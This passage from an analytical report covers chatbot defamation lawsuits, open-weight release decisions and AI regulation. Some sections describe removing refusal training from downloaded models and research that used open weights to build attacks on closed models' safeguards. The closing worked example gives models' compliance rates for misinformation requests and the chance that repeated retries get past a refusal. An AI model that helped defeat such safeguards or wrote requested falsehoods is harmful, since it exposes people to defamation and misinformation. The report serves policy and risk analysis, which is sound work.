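Google and Blackburn were each partly right about hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues proved that pre-training leads to errors, but a hosted service can look up an answer or filter it. One good answer is weak evidence that Google had solved the problem in Gemini.

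Removing Gemma from AI Studio stopped casual visitors from questioning it there, and Google could still monitor or cut off anyone who used the API. But the removal had no effect on downloaded copies, which run without contacting Google. It also protected only people who would have used AI Studio, since anyone can still encounter Gemma in another developer's application. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) had suggested that the change would at least keep hallucinations away from the general public. Blackburn's demand that Google shut its models down until it could control them would not have affected downloaded copies either.

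### How defamation law applies to a chatbot's answer

The usual American tests of a false statement of fact, publication, fault and damage are all harder to apply when software composed the statement.

Companies argue that a reasonable reader would not take a chatbot's answer as fact, because an on-screen notice warns of mistakes. Claimants who discover a falsehood by asking a chatbot about themselves have trouble proving publication, because an answer that only they have seen does not count. Damage can be financial or reputational, and some states also accept emotional distress.

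Fault is usually the hardest element to prove. A public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Adams (2026) explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* that a claimant who sues a company must ultimately prove this about the people there responsible for the publication. Because nobody at Google or OpenAI reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, claimants try to show that they warned the company and that it let the model repeat the falsehood.

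### What the courts have decided

| Case | Product | Who ran the model | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | ChatGPT | OpenAI | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta (Delaware) | Meta AI, built on Llama | Meta | Settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware) | Bard, Gemini and Gemma | Google, according to Starbuck | Judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 |
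| Keene v. Google (US federal court, Illinois) | AI Overviews | Google | Judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026 |
| Two publishers against Google (Munich) | AI Overviews | Google | Temporary injunction in June 2026 |

Walters v. OpenAI was apparently the first lawsuit over defamation by a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a real case about gun rights. After several failed attempts, it generated a summary in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host with no connection to the case, of embezzlement.

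Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, each sufficient by itself (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could be inaccurate, and he admitted he had not believed the answer (Loeb & Loeb, 2025, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*). Second, Walters failed to prove fault, and third, he failed to prove a right to damages. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate, but Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads the ruling as rejecting automatic liability for developers whenever their models make something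 up.

Walters would have had a stronger case on the first ground, though not necessarily on fault, if the person who read the answer had believed and repeated it.

In Starbuck's case against Meta, the false claim reached more readers and Meta received earlier warnings. Starbuck says in his complaint, *Starbuck v. Meta* (2025), that he learned in August 2024, from a screenshot posted on X, that Meta AI was falsely placing him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. His lawyer wrote to Meta the same day. Four days later, Facebook support advised the lawyer to contact whoever had posted the content, as if another user had written it.

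Starbuck alleges that Meta AI repeated the claim about the riot that December, after Meta had told his lawyer that it had improved the chatbot. The text version eventually stopped answering questions that named him. But when he asked it in April 2025 who had changed diversity policies at several large companies, it identified him and then repeated the claim. Meta AI's voice feature also repeated it. He sued that month. Duffy reports in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that the settlement made him an adviser to Meta on AI bias. No court ruled on his allegations.

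Only a model's host could apply even this imperfect block. According to the complaint, Meta AI was using Llama 3.1 in August 2024, and Meta had published that model's weights. If the false claim came from the weights and not from something Meta AI had found online, downloaded copies could keep repeating it no matter what Meta changed in its own chatbot.

Starbuck's suit against Google concerns 22 statements from August to October 2025. His complaint, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), attributes the mid-August statements to Gemma, which it describes as one of the tools Google hosts. Google moved to dismiss the case, arguing that he had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damage, but Judge Meghan Adams denied the motion in July 2026. When deciding a motion to dismiss, a Delaware judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and ask only whether he could possibly succeed.

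That low standard mattered because Starbuck relied partly on a Google chatbot's output to show that other people had received the statements. According to that output, the chatbot had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams accepted that this could be true. But a language model doesn't normally have access to usage records, so the number is probably made up too, and Starbuck will need better evidence at trial. He also says two people asked him in person about claims they had got from Google's AI, but his lawyer acknowledged that these people may be hard to identify.

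His evidence of fault may be stronger than Walters's. He had written to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams thought it possible that he had identified the falsehoods in these letters and that the responsible staff did not act "even while they could do so". She also noted that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, whereas Georgia law, as Google described it, does.

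Adams did not decide whether a chatbot's answer can be defamatory, because Google had conceded the point for the purposes of its motion. Her ruling is also not a good guide to who will win. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that OpenAI also failed to get Walters's case dismissed at the start, but won after both sides had produced evidence.

Google faces similar claims over AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, says the summaries still contained false information about his criminal record long after he first complained in May 2025. Google answered that the summaries came with a warning and were not statements of fact. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the judge found that the parties disputed whether the warning had appeared. Keene filed an amended complaint in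 October 2026 and has not yet proved his allegations.

The Munich court went furthest in holding a company liable for AI output. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* reports that AI Overviews had linked two publishers to scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies. According to ASIS, the court treated the summary as Google's own content because only Google could correct it, and held that a warning to check the answer was not enough to avoid liability. The ruling is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal.

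### Who might be liable for a downloaded copy

Suppose a developer releases a model's weights and a hobbyist publishes a version with the refusals removed. The owner of a website about a small town downloads this version and offers it to visitors as a chatbot. When one visitor asks it to recommend a dentist, it falsely replies that a particular dentist lost her licence for fraud, and the visitor cancels an appointment with her. If the dentist sued, she would usually need to prove only negligence, because she is a private individual.

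**The website's owner** is the dentist's most promising defendant. The owner chose the model, ran it and showed its answer to a visitor, so publication should be fairly easy to prove. To prove negligence, she could point to the lack of any filter, or to the choice of an uncensored model for a service that discusses real people. Her case would be stronger if she had complained and the owner had neither blocked her name nor switched off the chatbot. The Munich court's reasoning also supports holding the owner liable, because only the owner can correct this copy.

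The owner's best defence in the United States may be Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. AWS (2024), Amazon's cloud-computing business, described it in a court filing as broad protection for online services against civil claims over third-party content they host. It would normally cover an accusation that a visitor typed into the comments, but it is much less certain to cover a chatbot's answer. The owner could argue that the words came from a model other people made, and the dentist could reply that the owner's service composed them. Adams did not settle the question, because Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion.

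**The developer** published the model's weights and never saw the question or the answer. The dentist would have to persuade a court that releasing a model counts as publishing what a stranger's copy later writes, and no court appears to have ruled on this. She would also have to prove fault. Starbuck's letters may help him because Google could act on a warning by changing its own service, but a complaint to this developer would help her less because it has no access to the website's copy. She might argue instead, much as Blackburn did, that it was negligent to release a model known to invent accusations against real people. That argument comes close to the automatic liability that Cason rejected, and it concerns a developer's general duties more than defamation.

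The false statement is also technically difficult to trace because it could have come from the original weights, the hobbyist's changes, the owner's instructions or a web page the chatbot had consulted. An expert could ask the original model the same question many times. If its answers never included the accusation against the dentist, that would suggest the error arose later, though the original model might produce the accusation too rarely for the test to show it.

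**The hobbyist** is in much the same position as the developer, and no court appears to have ruled on a modifier's liability either. The dentist would have to show that the alteration helped cause the false statement. Removing refusals may not have contributed, because an unmodified model can also invent an accusation in reply to an innocent question. The link would be much clearer if the hobbyist had deliberately trained the model on lies about her. She would still have to find the hobbyist, who may be known only by a username on a model hub.

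**The visitor** asked a sincere question and was misled, so reading the answer creates no liability. Posting it on social media would be a new publication, as it was when people shared screenshots of Meta AI's claims about Starbuck. The dentist would then have to prove that the visitor was careless to repeat the accusation without checking it.

### When the user asks for the libel

The legal position is different if the visitor has a grudge against the dentist, runs the model at home and asks it for a news story about a fraud he knows never happened. Nobody has defamed her while he is the story's only reader. Once he posts it on the town's website, he has published a statement he knows is false, which would meet even the standard for public figures. Existing law needs little adjustment for this case, because he has used the model much as he might have used a hired writer.

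The user's involvement weakens the case against everyone else. The website's owner is now hosting a visitor's text, the situation Section 230 was written for. The developer can argue that the user chose the lie, and may have forbidden defamation in its licence, as Meta did for Llama 2. PYMNTS reports that a Google spokesman made a broader version of this argument about Starbuck's complaint, saying that a creative enough user can get a chatbot to produce something misleading.

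Many disputes will fall between cases where the user asked a sincere question and cases where the user set out to get a falsehood. The libel about a climate scientist at the Royal Society's event came from a test in which students were trying to obtain falsehoods, but a leading question can also draw out an accusation that the user half expected. A court could tell from a record of the conversation how hard the user had pushed. Google and OpenAI may hold such records for their own services, but if the conversation took place on the user's own computer, the user may have already deleted the only copy.

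## Release decisions from GPT-2 to 2026 and the rules that apply

Google could remove Gemma from AI Studio because it ran the site, but it no longer controlled the copies people had downloaded. A developer's choice of how to release a model largely determines how much it can later do about misinformation. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2 for almost nine months, partly because it feared fake news. The developers of 2026's leading open-weight models have paid much more attention to hacking and weapons than to misinformation. Most of the laws have similar priorities, except for labelling rules in the EU and China, which are hard to enforce against someone running a private copy.

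### The range of release options

Tse and colleagues treat release as a spectrum from fully closed to fully open, with several intermediate options. The developer has less control at each step down this table:

| Release option | Example | What the developer can do about misinformation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The full GPT-2 for most of 2019 | Retrain or delete the model before outsiders can use it |
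| Hosted app | ChatGPT | Filter answers, search logs for campaigns, close accounts and replace the model |
| Programming interface | GPT-3 in 2020 | Much the same, but customers build the product and the developer may not know who reads the text |
| Access for approved researchers | LLaMA in February 2023 | Turn applicants away, and cut them off later if the weights have stayed on its own servers |
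| Open weights, restrictive licence | Llama 2 | Publish a better version, and take action against people who break the terms if it can identify them |
| Open weights, permissive licence | gpt-oss | Publish a better version and hope that people install it |

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. This is the main argument for a staged release, in which the developer starts with a few users and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Tse and colleagues argue that staged release and access for vetted researchers keep many of the benefits of openness, such as outside scrutiny, without the full risk.

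Withholding a model only delays access to its capabilities, because other developers may soon release something similar. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and the gap had been shrinking.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion weights and could continue a news story from a sentence or two. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading articles, impersonate others online and automate spam, so it published only a version with 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

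OpenAI used the intervals between releases to gather evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible they found the models' text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for a version half its size. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but considered it too unreliable for a platform to use alone. By November, the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

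The Cornell scores were a good reason to finish the release, since the full model was hardly more convincing than one that people could already download. The lack of known misuse was a weaker reason, because OpenAI could not see what people did with private copies. The delay was also becoming less useful, because in August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates trained and published a model of the same size, using about $50,000 of cloud computing.

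OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an API. One reason it gave was that an API made it easier to respond to misuse. It did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in 2025.

### LLaMA and the senators' letter

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 as a group of models for researchers, who had to apply for the weights and accept a non-commercial licence. Meta wanted people without large computing budgets to be able to study problems such as bias, toxicity and misinformation. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan.

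Meta's main precaution was vetting researchers, and it failed because Meta had sent them the files. If Meta had kept the weights on its own servers, a careless or dishonest researcher could have shared only a password, which Meta could have cancelled. Meta sent takedown notices to websites offering the leaked weights, but copies were already spreading.

In June 2023 two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They criticised Meta for releasing LLaMA with so few restrictions and warned of fraud, harassment and malware. They also pointed out that LLaMA wrote a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money, which ChatGPT declined to write.

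That comparison was about training. Meta had trained the LLaMA models it distributed only to predict text, not to refuse requests. It could have added refusals before release, though the later experiments on tampering suggest that determined users would have removed them. Other developers soon built chatbots on LLaMA, including Vicuna, which Vykopal and colleagues judged to be among the most dangerous models in their disinformation test.

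### Llama 2 and outside scrutiny

Six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2 to the public. Zuckerberg argued that open software is safer because more people can examine it and fix its faults. TIME reported that Meta expected the "wisdom of crowds" to make AI safer over time, while critics said the public release made Llama 2 easier to abuse than OpenAI's hosted models.

Meta took more precautions than it had with LLaMA, including refusal training, red-teaming and an acceptable use policy that banned disinformation.

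Meta's argument depends on outsiders finding faults and somebody fixing them. Outsiders did find faults in Llama 2, but the only well-documented change that followed was to Meta's advice about the system prompt. Outside scrutiny could make successive models safer over several years, but it does not repair the versions people already have.

### gpt-oss

OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It wanted people to be able to run and adapt capable models on their own computers, and preferred that they build on American models. It filtered the training data, tested the worst an attacker could do with the models, and offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems.

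OpenAI did test the models for unintended errors. It used two sets of factual questions, without letting the models search the web:

| Test | Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | gpt-oss-120b | 17 | 78 |
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-20b | 7 | 91 |
| PersonQA, facts about public figures | gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 49 |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-20b | 16 | 53 |

The models declined to answer the remaining questions. The second test is relevant to defamation because a model that gives wrong answers to half the questions about real people may occasionally invent something damaging. But the questions were about ordinary facts, so the scores do not measure how often a model would accuse someone of a crime.

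OpenAI's main refusal tests covered subjects such as hate, extremism, self-harm and illicit activity, but had no separate category for requests to write misinformation.

Four months before the release, OpenAI had also removed persuasion from the list of severe risks in its safety framework. It said it would instead deal with persuasion by restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse. Neither measure works well for gpt-oss, which people can run privately.

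### Chinese releases in 2026

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026, citing the risk that people could use it for harm as well as good. According to Tse and colleagues, in a document Z.AI co-wrote, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. The company then offered broader access, including an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

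This is close to OpenAI's approach to GPT-2, but it suits cybersecurity better than misinformation. Security companies that get a model early can find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers have the model. Fact-checkers with early access could study the model's style, but they cannot correct false articles before they are written.

Moonshot's precautions for Kimi K3.1 Pro also focused on hacking. Its published figures on false claims, like OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, measure the model's mistakes, not whether it would write a false article on request.

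The framework that Z.AI helped write goes further than these releases. It adopts "red lines" from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab, including one on large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation. Under the framework, a developer should suspend the release of a model that crosses a red line. It recommends staged or restricted access for models with tolerable risks, and stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones. A developer that followed it would have to assess the risk of mass manipulation, but would not have to assess every request for a misleading health article.

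### Meta's return to open weights

Zuckerberg has never promised to publish every model. He wrote in 2024 that open source was necessary for a positive AI future, but he also said on a podcast that a big enough change in capabilities might make it unsafe to release a model openly (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family, as a closed model. Only selected partners could use the API, which made the model harder to get than rivals' paid products (Fortune, 2026). Meta hoped to open later versions.

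Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a laptop. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that he also wanted American open models to compete with those from DeepSeek and Moonshot. She also suggests a commercial motive, since Meta's recent models had fallen behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

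Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that it will release "some" open models. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it had not decided whether to publish the weights, but it still planned to publish those of version 1.2 (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Meta therefore now decides model by model. An independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This could matter for misinformation if the board adds it to the criteria.

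In October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, 816 billion in total. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the company gave the model extra safety training because of the risks of open weights, and tested it for "the most severe risks". The model met Meta's thresholds for release. Meta's own licence lets many developers use it free of charge, and it can run on a pair of powerful desktop computers. The announcement does not mention misinformation.

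Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for the smaller model, gives more detail. Meta tested mainly for four kinds of risk:

- **Content safety** covers refusals of harmful requests and sensible answers to borderline ones.
- **Agentic risk** covers what the model does when it acts on a user's behalf, such as whether it asks before doing something irreversible.
- **Privacy** covers how it handles personal information when it deals with other people.
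- **Preparedness** covers chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of human control.

Requests for misinformation could fall under content safety, but the card's description of that category does not mention them. The two safety benchmarks in its results table measure privacy and resistance to hidden instructions. Meta also recommends that people who build products on Muse Glimmer add their own safeguards, but someone using the model to write propaganda has no reason to do so.

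Muse Glimmer did not count as "frontier AI" under Meta's safety framework because it is less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed its severe risks anyway and rated them moderate or lower. Ranking models by capability makes sense for biological weapons, where a weak model may be useless, but is a much poorer guide to misinformation risk, since the models CopyCop probably used had only eight billion weights.

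By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI, according to Bengio and colleagues. These frameworks make developers more likely to test models for weapons and cyberattack risks before release. None of the recent releases described here came with published figures for how often the model would write misinformation on request. Outside researchers have had to measure that, usually after the weights were released.

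### The EU AI Act

Since August 2025, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has imposed four duties on companies that bring new general-purpose models to the European market. They must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

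Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but not from the others. Under the Act, a model is open-source only if people can freely use, modify and share it, and the developer publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that ban commercial use or require very large users to get separate permission. Llama 2's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get such permission. The commercial terms for Muse Spark Open may disqualify it too.

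Constantin stresses that the exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which is where the most capable releases are likely to fall. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. A common estimate for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its weights at a time, so it would reach the threshold after about 40 trillion tokens. Meta trained the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. That took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, or 7% of the threshold.

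The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It names four risks that developers should always assess, including harmful manipulation, which covers the use of deception to distort the beliefs of large populations. Of the Act's rules for models, this part comes closest to addressing disinformation. OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it must still obey the Act.

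These duties would not have stopped CopyCop. A model small enough to run on a cheap server usually falls far below the threshold, and a mistaken or dishonest article about one vaccine is unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

The Act also does little about people who remove a model's refusals. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model, and removing refusals normally takes a tiny fraction of that.

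### Labels and product liability in the EU

The AI Act's transparency rules apply more directly to misinformation. From August 2026, companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would give systems already on the market more time to comply. Anyone who uses AI professionally to write text that informs the public about matters of public interest must also disclose the use of AI, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

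Open-source systems are not exempt from these rules. A fake local newspaper with machine-written articles would probably break them, and regulators would not have to prove that any article was false. But they would have to find the publisher, and CopyCop's apparent operator lives in Moscow. The rule also covers only undisclosed AI text, so a company could publish a false claim about sunscreen and still comply if it clearly labeled the text as AI-generated.

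From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on product liability treat software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The rules do not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who shares a model for free should be safe from such claims. A company that publishes weights to support its business may find it harder to argue that the release was non-commercial.

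A business that builds a free model into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the model. Suppose a clinic buys a chatbot based on open weights, the chatbot tells a patient to stop chemotherapy, and she is harmed as a result. She could try to claim compensation from the company that sold the chatbot, even if the model's developer is exempt. If another company had substantially altered the model before putting it on the market, that company could count as the manufacturer.

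The seller could still argue that her claim is about false information rather than defective software, because information is not a product under the directive that sets out these rules. National courts will have to decide the difficult question of how to distinguish the two.

The new rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. They do not cover damage to reputation, so the dentist whom a chatbot falsely accused of fraud would still have to rely on defamation law.

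### The United States

American federal policy has moved from monitoring open-weight models to encouraging them. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published a report, ordered by President Biden, on models with widely available weights. The NTIA discussed disinformation as one of the risks but found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

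President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, his administration said the government should support open models but developers should decide how to release their own. It also told NIST, the standards agency, to remove references to misinformation from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks.

State laws on the most advanced models focus on catastrophes, which would almost never include harm from a false article. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similar.

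California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio that their systems generate. A provider that licenses its system must require licensees to keep the system's ability to add these marks, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed it. From January 2027, websites that offer models for download must not knowingly supply systems that do not add these marks. This would apply to model hubs such as Hugging Face, but the marking rules do not cover text.

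The First Amendment protects much false speech, which makes it hard to outlaw false content itself. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content because it violated the First Amendment. He also blocked a related law on online platforms because it conflicted with Section 230. Defamation and fraud are illegal with or without AI, but courts would probably strike down a general ban on machine-written misinformation.

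In December 2025, Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these laws stay in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

### China

China requires labels on AI-generated text as well as on images, audio and video. Since September 2025, companies that offer AI services to the public have had to add a visible label to generated content and record its origin in the file's metadata. Social networks must check for these labels and metadata and tell readers when a post is, or may be, AI-generated. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels, or supplying tools to do so.

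A service can provide text without a visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling the text. The service must then keep a record for at least six months, which could help investigators trace a false story. Nobody keeps such a record when someone runs a private copy of a model. That person must still declare that the text is AI-generated when posting it on a Chinese social network, but the network may have no metadata to check.

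Separate Chinese rules from 2023 forbid public AI services to generate false and harmful information. They address misinformation more directly than the EU's or America's rules for developers, but they also prohibit content that threatens state power or the socialist system, so a service could break the rules by generating a true statement that the government dislikes. Like most of the labelling rules, they apply mainly to companies that serve the public in China.

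Chinese guidance on open-weight models goes further than the binding rules. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn people about the risks of downloaded models and specify prohibited uses. This would make responsibilities clearer, but it relies on users to follow the rules once they have the weights.

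The labelling rules also have little effect on propaganda aimed at other countries. The Chinese law-enforcement programme that reportedly experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 ran models on its own computers and posted on foreign platforms, where Chinese social networks' checks do not apply.

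## Weighing openness against control of misuse

Few current rules apply to someone who runs a private copy of a model, so a developer has to settle most questions about misuse before publishing the weights. The decision to release depends on how much harm the model would enable beyond what people can already do, and on whether the benefits justify that added harm. Researchers have worked out how to ask these questions but have little data to answer them.

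### The marginal-risk test

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a six-step test for added harm, adapted from methods that computer security specialists use to analyse threats. They then checked how much of the test existing research had covered, using one study for each of seven kinds of misuse. For disinformation, they chose Musser's 2023 analysis of how much money language models could save propagandists.

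| Step | Question | What the disinformation study covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Clear: propagandists who want cheap content |
| 2. Existing risk | How much harm do they do without open models? | Partial: examples of mass posting, but not its effect on society |
| 3. Existing defences | How well do current defences work? | Missing: some defences mentioned, none evaluated |
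| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | Missing: cheaper writing, but no evidence that the extra text works |
| 5. Ease of defence | Could better defences cope with the addition? | Partial: the cost of evading monitoring, but not what social networks could do |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does the analysis assume? | Clear |

Only one of the seven studies, on child sexual abuse material, covered every step. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the disinformation study had not shown an increase from open models, which is different from concluding that open models add little disinformation. They expected distributing content, which includes maintaining fake accounts and avoiding moderation, to cost more than writing it.

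Some of the paper's authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which have an interest in open models. But the test does not always favour openness. The paper found that open image models add considerable risk when people use them to make sexual pictures of others without consent, because there were documented victims and the models made the task much easier for non-experts.

The test is also not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It does not compare benefits with risks or account for what is lost by withholding the model, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

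### Whether text was the bottleneck

In March 2023, shortly after LLaMA leaked, Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan had argued in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that propagandists were not limited by their ability to produce text. Models slightly less capable than LLaMA had been available for years, they wrote, yet they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. They doubted that such use had gone unreported, because other misuse was widely reported, including students cheating and machine-written stories overwhelming a science fiction magazine.

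They credited Seth Lazar with their explanation, which was that producing lies had never been the expensive part of an influence operation. They suspected the same was true of spam, since a spammer's main difficulty is finding the few people who will fall for a scam.

As a check on their view, Narayanan and Kapoor also proposed that people reconsider the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use a few months after the leak. Investigators eventually found such use, but the network of fake Americans on X did not start leaking text from an uncensored model until June 2024, more than a year later. That network's posts drew hardly any reactions, so the argument about distribution has held up better than the argument from the absence of cases.

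Bengio and colleagues report that distributing content often costs more than generating it. They also report that AI companies' investigations of influence operations found little sign that the content was widely shared, and that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. The 1% figure is probably too low, since machine-written text is hard to recognise.

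Narayanan and Kapoor thought the greater threat was personalised conversation, which can persuade people more than a single message sent to everybody. Later experiments on political opinions support their view of conversation. The evidence for personalisation is weaker. Bengio and colleagues cite some studies in which it added about three percentage points and others in which it added little or nothing.

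The strongest challenge to the distribution argument is that software might automate distribution too. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia describe a system of AI agents that aimed false claims about heart medication at an online forum for people anxious about their health. They write that within seven days the campaign had reached more than 85,000 people, 347 genuine users were repeating its claims, and searches for "natural heart supplements" had risen by 35% in the target group.

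If this happened as described, distribution is a much weaker barrier than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed. But the account does not explain how anyone measured these effects, or if the system ran on real social networks rather than in a simulation. It also mentions no comparison group to show whether the campaign caused the rise in searches. The documented operations, most of which struggled to find an audience, are better evidence.

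### A decision that nobody can reverse

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) makes the main case against releasing the most capable models. Anyone with the weights can get around the safeguards and train the model for harmful purposes without oversight, and developers can't undo the release if serious harm follows.

They also dispute the comparison with open-source software. Publishing a program's code usually helps defenders more than attackers, because outsiders can find and fix flaws. Flaws in an AI model take longer to study and often have no simple fix.

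Releasing a model's weights can also make closed models easier to misuse. Seger and colleagues describe research that used the weights of open models to develop attacks on safeguards, and these attacks also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. The harm from an open model may therefore include misuse of other companies' services.

Their recommendation is narrower than these arguments might suggest. They thought openness had brought substantial net benefits so far, and were mainly concerned with future models that could cause great physical harm or disrupt society. They counted the ability to produce highly persuasive, personalised disinformation at scale as dangerous, but a model that writes an ordinary false article about sunscreen falls well short of that.

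Bengio and colleagues agree that release is irreversible, that users can remove safeguards and that private use is hard to monitor. Kapoor, Bommasani and Seger all belonged to the group that wrote the Bengio report, so both sides accept these points. Bengio and colleagues add that businesses inherit the flaws of the open models they build on, so a clinic may keep using a model with a known error.

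The main reply is that closed models are not reliably safe either, so an assessor has to test their defences instead of assuming they work. Permanence also has advantages, because a downloaded model stays available. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire closed models, which prevents other scientists from repeating experiments on them.

A company that underestimates the misuse of a hosted model can quickly add a filter, but it cannot recall weights it has published. It should therefore want stronger evidence before publishing weights than before hosting a model, even if its best estimate of the harm is the same. This argument is strongest where a single misuse could be catastrophic. A false article usually does less damage, and other people can rebut it, although a patient who stops treatment because of one may suffer irreversible harm.

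### A worked example

The NATO centre's scores allow a rough calculation of marginal risk by one measure, how often a model complies with requests for misinformation. The uncensored model complied with 80% of the prompts, about 1.1 times the rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model (71.25%), and about 14 times the rate of Claude-4-Sonnet (5.75%).

People who want false articles would gain little from an uncensored open model if every closed model behaved like Gemini, but a great deal if every closed model behaved like Claude. The added risk of open weights therefore grows as closed models get better at refusing such requests, even if open models do not change. For now, though, a user can choose the most compliant closed model, so the improvement has to reach the most compliant models before it makes much difference.

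Users can also try again after a refusal. If a model complies with a share p of requests, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Model | One attempt | Five attempts | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 5.75% | 26% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 61% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.25% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| Uncensored model | 80% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

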